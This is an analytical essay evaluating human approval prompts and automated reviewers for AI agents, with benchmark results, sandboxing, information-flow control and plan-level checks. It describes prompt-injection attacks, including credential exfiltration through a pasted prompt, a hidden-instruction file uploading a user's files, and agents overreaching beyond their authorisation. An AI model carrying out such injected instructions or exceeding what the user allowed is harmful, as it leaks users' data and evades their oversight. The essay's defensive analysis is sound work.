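Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test models against prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each on every model, using attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded under Auto-review and 19.03% in Full Access mode, which has no reviewer.

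The zero result is weak evidence that auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even in bypass mode, where only 0.09% succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left auto mode's safeguards almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had more attacks to stop and cut the number that succeeded by about 69%, so this test is better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer than for Anthropic's.

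The comparison between the companies has other limits. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the same browser tools, which left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Ten runs of one scenario are much less informative than ten different scenarios. A determined attacker would also adapt to the product instead of working through a fixed set of scenarios.

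According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher, Rehberger, reported in August 2026 that his attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded 60–80% of the time. The main attack worked in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, but three successes show that zero in 720 doesn't mean immunity.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

The remaining evidence comes from real use in May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, started at 7. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

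These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose six in every 10,000 sessions in each mode end in serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all six. If they flag 95 sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 250 per 10,000 in auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although serious harm is equally common in both modes.

The users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and people who follow that advice have more opportunities to cause harm at level 7. Some users in manual mode had also written broad allow rules, which let commands run without a prompt. The gap may still reflect a benefit of auto mode, but showing that would require randomly assigning users to each mode and counting harm across all their sessions.

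### Independent tests

Ji and colleagues, at universities in Hong Kong and Zurich, tested auto mode in April on a harder problem. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale branches. They placed things the user had authorised the agent to touch next to similar things the user hadn't. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

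Part of that came from the test environment, which lacked some of the usual command-line tools. The agent edited the underlying data files directly instead, and auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder. The classifier did no better on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so overall it didn't distinguish between the two. Only 32.8% of tasks ended safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% in bypass mode.

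This result is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose cases near the edge of what the user had allowed. A model also labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The result applies to the March design, before Anthropic gave the classifier more facts, but it fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier is better at recognising danger than at recognising whether the user has consented.

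*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) tested reviewers separately from the agent. In one of its 97 office tasks, the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and change the rent payment. The agent could use the same tool to redirect a different payment to a stranger, which the task doesn't require. The researchers generated thousands of such unneeded calls and recorded which ones each reviewer would allow, giving irreversible actions involving money or other people 27 times the weight of a harmless read. They compared auto mode with four research systems, all using the same model to make decisions.

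| System | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Injection attacks it would let through | Legitimate calls refused | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 30.1% | 12.7% | 1.3–2.5% | −3.4 points |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 4.1% | 5.4% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 2.6% | 32.3% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 5.6% | 13.3% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 7.6% | 29.4% | −35.1 points |

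Auto mode was the most permissive of the five and refused the fewest legitimate calls. A list of the tools each task needed, with no limits on how the agent used them, would have allowed 35.5%. Stricter review doesn't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Progent, which writes a set of rules for each task and updates it along the way, completed as many tasks as an agent with no safeguard.

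Some of the gap arises because auto mode is meant to block actions that look dangerous, whereas Sharma and colleagues count everything a task doesn't need. They also presented each call to auto mode without the steps before it, and based most of their labels on their own rules about what a task requires. When rerun on identical input, auto mode gave the same verdict about 95% of the time.

A reviewer's gaps matter only if the agent proposes something harmful. Sharma and colleagues found that the attack they tried from this benchmark no longer worked on their agent, even without a safeguard. Trajectory Labs found much the same with Claude in bypass mode. Users of auto mode therefore rely heavily on the agent to resist manipulation, and the classifier only partly protects them when the agent fails to.

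### The case that people remain necessary

Wang and colleagues gave three reasons for keeping a person in the decision: requests can be imprecise, only the user has some of the context, and attackers can manipulate automated reviewers.

Tests support the claim that imprecise requests are part of the problem. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code without its permission checks on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the request stated what the agent could touch. The agent overreached in 17.1% of runs without that statement and in none with it. But vague wording can't be the whole problem, because Ji and colleagues found no clear link between how specific a request was and how often auto mode missed unauthorised actions.

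The argument about missing context combines facts with user preferences. Software can look up facts such as whether a repository is public, and Anthropic improved its classifier by supplying facts of this kind. But nothing on the computer may record whether the user wants a colleague to see an unfinished draft. Wang and colleagues are right that no improvement in the model can recover a preference the user never expressed.

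Attackers can also target reviewers, but a reviewer doesn't have to read the same text as the agent. Auto mode blocks the most direct attack by withholding tool results from the reviewer. An attacker can still try to make the agent propose a harmful action that looks innocent, a trick that also works on people. Nobody has published a test that attacks the same reviewer with and without tool results, which would show how much withholding them helps.

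Wang and colleagues' evidence from industry was already out of date. They write that risk-based screening had "zero production adoption" in April 2026 and that no deployed system trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. But Anthropic had released auto mode as a preview in March. Auto mode blocks risky actions, whereas Wang and colleagues had in mind a system that prompts the user, but it was still a commercial product in which a model screened actions by risk and checked them against the user's request. Auto-review followed in April, and their own classification lists Cursor among the systems that screen by risk.

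The industry's choice between human and automated review doesn't reliably show whether human approval works, because companies also want agents that run without interruption. Wang and colleagues argued that the industry's reliance on people showed that human approval works, but by the same reasoning the later move to automated review would show that it doesn't.

Wang and colleagues' argument is weakest where it concludes that users should check each action because the intentions are theirs. Only users can decide what they want, but that doesn't make them good at spotting dangerous commands, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the ones its classifier blocked. Wang and colleagues accept that today's prompts work badly and want models to help people decide. That is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't require a person to answer every prompt.

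### Which decisions a model can take over

A model can take over an approval decision when the user's request is enough to determine whether the action is allowed. For example, a request to summarise an inbox doesn't authorise the agent to send contracts to a stranger, and a request to fix a bug doesn't authorise it to publish the company's passwords. Catching these violations requires checking every action with the same care, which a model does better than a tired person. The model will still miss some, so the agent should not have access to any secret that must never leak.

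Other decisions depend on a fact that the proposed action doesn't reveal. Wu and colleagues found that auto mode had allowed commands with hidden destructive effects. A person reading the same commands would have been no more likely to catch them. The remedy is to obtain the missing fact, and a model can often decide once it has it.

The decisions that remain depend on what the user wants. For example, the agent may have to decide which of two old jobs with similar names is safe to cancel, whether to add $12 insurance to a travel booking, or whether to send a finished report early to a client who would probably like to see it. A reviewer can detect that such an action spends money or reaches another person, but if the user hasn't expressed a preference, it can only guess or leave the decision to the user. When auto mode blocks an action, the user isn't always asked, because the agent may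 try another approach on its own.

An automated reviewer could use a record of the user's earlier choices to answer some of these questions. When Sharma and colleagues gave Permission Assistant a history of correct decisions on other tasks, the weighted share of unneeded calls it allowed fell from 8.1% to 2.2%, but it also refused more calls the tasks required. The researchers built that history from the same answers they used for scoring, so every past decision in it was right. A real user's history would be less reliable, because it would include approvals the user gave without reading the prompt.

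## Asking less often and at better moments

If the harness asks only about decisions that users alone can make, users can give those decisions more attention. The harness then needs another way to control the actions it no longer asks about.

### Sandboxes and the 84% figure

According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), putting Claude Code's shell commands in a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The operating system lets each command change files only in the project folder and reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic to approved domains. If a command tries to reach a new domain, the user gets a prompt. The limits also cover every program the command starts, so a script hidden behind "make clean" can't avoid them.

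An agent needs both limits. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send the user's SSH key to an attacker. Without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain access to the network.

For the hypothetical user with 15,000 prompts a year, three of them harmful, an 84% cut would leave 2,400. If those included all three harmful ones, the reading time for each additional harmful prompt caught would fall from 28 hours to about 4.4. But a command that deletes the project's own source code stays inside the boundary, so it runs without a prompt. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the 84%, and the figure doesn't show whether users caught more of the dangerous requests that remained.

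A sandbox can stop some attacks that a user or automated reviewer would have no reason to question. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included routine setup steps, but it also told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, comparing the action with the user's request would have revealed nothing wrong, but blocking the network connection would still have kept the credentials from being sent.

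Attackers can still steal data through a destination that the sandbox allows. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that sandboxing ensures that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but an outside report about Claude Cowork later showed that this claim was too strong. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own, and its list of approved domains included Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. In the reported attack, a file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's other files to that account, and the proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination.

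Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that rejects any request without the session's own credentials. The company now treats approval of a domain as permission to use everything the domain offers. That is a serious problem for email, because a mail service can deliver messages to anyone. A sandbox that lets the agent use the mailbox can't allow a reply to a colleague while blocking an email that sends contracts to a stranger.

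Prompts that ask users to approve exceptions to a boundary can also undermine it. Anthropic warns that a tired user can mistakenly let Claude Code run a command outside its sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no way to grant such exceptions, because the company didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. A boundary without exceptions doesn't require the user's attention, but it also blocks legitimate work that its designers didn't foresee.

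### Asking when private data and untrusted text meet

The harness can tell the two emails apart if it tracks where data came from and who may see it. Security researchers call this information-flow control. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents at Microsoft. Each piece of data has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Data made from several sources takes the most restrictive label of each kind, so everything the model writes after reading a stranger's message is labeled untrusted.

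The harness checks an outgoing message against two rules. The "trusted action" rule allows it if the agent decided to send it before reading anything untrusted. The "permitted flow" rule allows it if every recipient is already allowed to read the data. The harness has to ask for approval only when neither rule allows the message.

| Proposed email | Has the agent read untrusted text? | May the recipient read the data? | Result |
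|---|---|---|---|
| The contracts, to a client the user named, before the agent opens any mail | No | No | Runs |
| Meeting notes, to a colleague who has access to them | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| The contracts, to the stranger's address | Yes | No | The user decides |

This works even if nobody recognises the injected line. But an agent that reads an inbox will soon have read something untrusted, and after that many of its actions would need approval. FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system, reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text in variables, placeholders that the main model, which chooses the actions, can pass on without receiving their contents. A separate, isolated model can read the forty messages and put its summary in another variable for the user, so the stranger's instruction never reaches the main model.

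Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES into a system called Prudentia. Prudentia tells the main model about the labels and rules so that the model can plan actions that need fewer approvals. It can also ask the user to endorse a text, which means marking it as trusted. If a colleague's email contains a to-do list with ten consequential actions, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action.

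The researchers measure autonomy in two ways. The human-in-the-loop load is the number of approvals an agent needs across all the tasks it completes. The other measure is

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals each ÷ all tasks.

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking anybody. They tested four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

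| Agent | Approvals across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with labels and rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Adding labels and rules to the basic agent cut approvals by a third without reducing the number of tasks it completed. Earlier studies had reported losses of up to 30% in task completion from this kind of protection, because they gave the unprotected agent unlimited approvals and the protected one none.

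With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8. Prudentia also completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%. The approval counts include only completed tasks, so an agent can lower its count by failing at tasks that need many approvals. The 2.5-point gap in completion probably explains little of the difference here.

On WASP, a test of browser agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit, attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to base a decision on untrusted text, which an assistant handling a contract renewal has to do constantly.

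The researchers counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would refuse any harmful request that reached them. The guarantee therefore covers only the actions that run without a prompt. When an action does require approval, security still depends on how often the user catches harmful requests.

Endorsement makes each mistake more serious. A user who skims the colleague's email and misses an eleventh instruction has approved that action along with the other ten. Endorsement may still be worthwhile, since reading one email properly is easier than reading ten prompts, but only if the prompt makes clear that endorsing a text lets the agent act on everything in it.

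The rules also don't catch ordinary mistakes. An agent can misunderstand the request and delete the wrong folder, and if it hasn't yet read any outside text, it still satisfies the trusted-action rule. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their method can replace approvals for security but not for model errors.

Wang and colleagues argue that commercial products lack such labels because the labels don't match how people think about data. They suggest starting by simply dividing sources into trusted and untrusted. A harness could classify many of the sources itself, for instance by treating all mail from outside the company as untrusted. Deciding who may read each contract is harder, and a wrong label there would let a leak through without a prompt.

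### What an approved plan covers

In Anthropic's figures, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. This gap could arise even if users read plans no more closely than single requests. Suppose a plan contains 16 separate choices and the user objects to each one independently 3% of the time, the same rate as for single requests. The chance of at least one objection is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%.

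Some rejections may only be requests to change one step, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users indicate whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. To test whether people read plans more closely, researchers could insert a harmful step into some plans and count how many users notice it. Anthropic's experiment did this with commands but not with plans.

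A plan reaches the user at a good moment, just after they have described the task and before the agent starts work. Wang and colleagues propose that agents look for ambiguities at this stage and ask about them together, instead of interrupting later. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask for clarification raised success on unclear tasks by up to 74%.

But approving a plan before the agent reads hostile text doesn't guarantee that its later actions will be safe. In the inbox example, the agent might propose to open the forty messages, write a summary and show it to the user. The plan is accurate, and any careful user would approve it. Then the agent reads the stranger's message and tries to forward the contracts. A harness that treats the approval as permission to stop asking will let the email go out, but one that holds the agent to the plan can block it, because forwarding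 files was not one of the steps.

Kolluri and colleagues mention a research system, CaMeL, whose plan cannot depend on anything the tools return later, so injected text can't add a step. This also means the agent can't do a job where the next step depends on what it reads, such as working through the to-do list in a colleague's email. Injected text can still do harm if the plan leaves out details. For example, a plan to "send the signed contract to the supplier" doesn't include the address, which a hostile message could supply. Either the user has to approve the address as part of the plan, or the harness has to check where it came from when the agent fills it in.

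### When to check during a task

When the agent can redo its work, the best time for a check depends mainly on how much work a mistake would waste. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people use three existing agents. Seven of them disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was also unpopular, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

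When the result was wrong, participants usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point. The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time if the next check comes after a given step:

expected time = C + P₀R₀ + Σ Pₘ(Dₘ + Fₘ + Aₘ + Rₘ).

C is the time to check the result, P₀ is the chance that every step since the last check is correct, and R₀ is the expected time for the rest of the task. Pₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step m. Dₘ is the time to find that mistake, Fₘ the time to explain the correction, Aₘ the time the agent needs to redo the work, and Rₘ the expected time still needed after that. An algorithm works backwards from the last step and chooses the checks that give the lowest total.

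In the study's shopping task, for example, the agent took eight steps of 20 seconds each. If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. A check after the fourth step cuts this to 80 seconds. If the mistake is in the last step, the agent redoes only that step either way, so the earlier check wastes the user's time.

The researchers tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone did each kind of task once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They reduced it by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine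 of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled checks.

The experiment favoured extra checks because six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake. The researchers' assumed accuracy for each step implies mistakes in only about two-thirds of tasks, and extra checks would help less with a more reliable agent. The user study also compared their schedule only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show that the schedule works better than a simple check halfway through.

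The only harm in the model was lost time, and there were no attacks. The schedule therefore suits work that the agent can redo. An agent sorting forty messages could pause for a check after the first ten, so that a misunderstanding doesn't affect the other thirty. But a check five minutes after the contracts have gone out is too late to stop them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems require checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent is.

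### Checks at the receiving service

Some approval requests come from the service the agent is using rather than from the harness. A consent screen is meant to ensure that the account holder personally approves another company's access to the account, so an agent that can click it defeats its purpose. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) proposes that the service accept such a request only if it matches what the user named in the task.

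Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the task authorises. If the task authorises access to an account, the list names the company and the account. If it authorises a webhook (an address to which a service automatically sends data about future events), the list gives the exact address. A request to summarise a page authorises neither, so the list is empty. Text that the agent reads later can change what the agent asks for, but it can't change the list.

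Hossen tested the check on a purpose-built website, with browser agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Without the check, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. When it was on, they still sent the request in all 70 runs, but the service rejected every one. All 73 legitimate runs, in which the task had named the action, succeeded with the check on. A written instruction that only the user's task could authorise access was much less effective, and 7 of 10 attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded.

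The list has to be specific. When the task named one account and the page requested access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong request in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted none in eight runs. A list that named only the company would have let Haiku's requests through.

This check adds no prompt when the user has already named the action. But a user who writes "complete any pending setup" has to restate the request with the exact address, even if the address on the page is legitimate. The service also has to recognize that an agent is using the account and receive the list through a channel that web pages can't alter. Hossen supplied the list directly or extracted it from two fixed forms of request, so the experiment doesn't show how often software would extract the wrong list from a request in the user's own words. The runs also repeated a small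 set of pages. An attacker could look for an equivalent action on a part of the service that lacks the check.

Blocking the agent also doesn't stop the attacker's instruction from reaching the user. In 49 of the 53 runs in which the service refused to grant access, the agent's final report listed approving that access as a next step. A user who trusts the report may then approve the access on the real consent screen, and the service has no reason to refuse. The service should therefore tell the user directly that it rejected a request and why.

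### Dividing up the actions in an inbox

The table shows one way to combine these methods for the user who asked for a summary of the morning's inbox. The harness would choose the settings from the user's request before the agent opens any mail, so that a hostile message can't influence them.

| Treatment | Actions | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Read and search messages; write the summary; save a draft | Nothing leaves the user's account |
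| Run, with a way to undo | Archive or label messages; move them to a bin that keeps them for 30 days | The harness lists every change and can reverse it |
| Block outright | Delete permanently; send passwords; set up automatic forwarding; give another company access | The user has to name the action in a new request or do it personally |
| Ask the user | Send private files to someone who doesn't already have access; pay; accept a deadline or price on the user's behalf | The prompt shows the recipient, the files or amount, and where the details came from |

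For the summary, even the last row is unnecessary. The task involves no sending or paying, so the harness can withhold those tools, and the attempt to forward the contracts fails without prompting the user. The user would see no prompts that morning unless they asked for something more.

Reversible actions still need some safeguards. A hijacked agent could archive a warning from the user's bank, and the user can't undo that without knowing the message existed. The harness should show its own list of moved messages beside the summary instead of relying on the agent to mention them. It should also limit how many messages the agent can move before the user looks at the list.

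The prompts matter when the task is to sort out the contract renewal, because sending files to outsiders is then part of the job and the harness can't simply block it. If the user named the client's address in the request, the email can go there without another prompt. If the agent found the address in a message, the harness should show the full address and the message it came from, and note that the user has never written to it before. A user who sees that the address for a client's contract came from a stranger's invoice is much more likely to catch the attack than one who sees only the client's name.

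Suppose this arrangement reduces the 60 prompts a day to two, or 500 a year, and the user spends 30 seconds on each because it contains more information. Suppose the fixed rules also block one of the year's three harmful requests, and the other two reach the user. If reading still raises the chance of catching each one from 10% to 60%, the user spends about 4.2 hours a year and catches, on average, one more harmful request than someone who hardly looks. With 60 prompts a day at ten seconds each, catching one more took about 28 hours.

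All of this would still fail to stop an attacker who has taken over the client's real email account. The contracts would go to an address that the user named, so neither the labels nor the prompt would give any reason not to send them.
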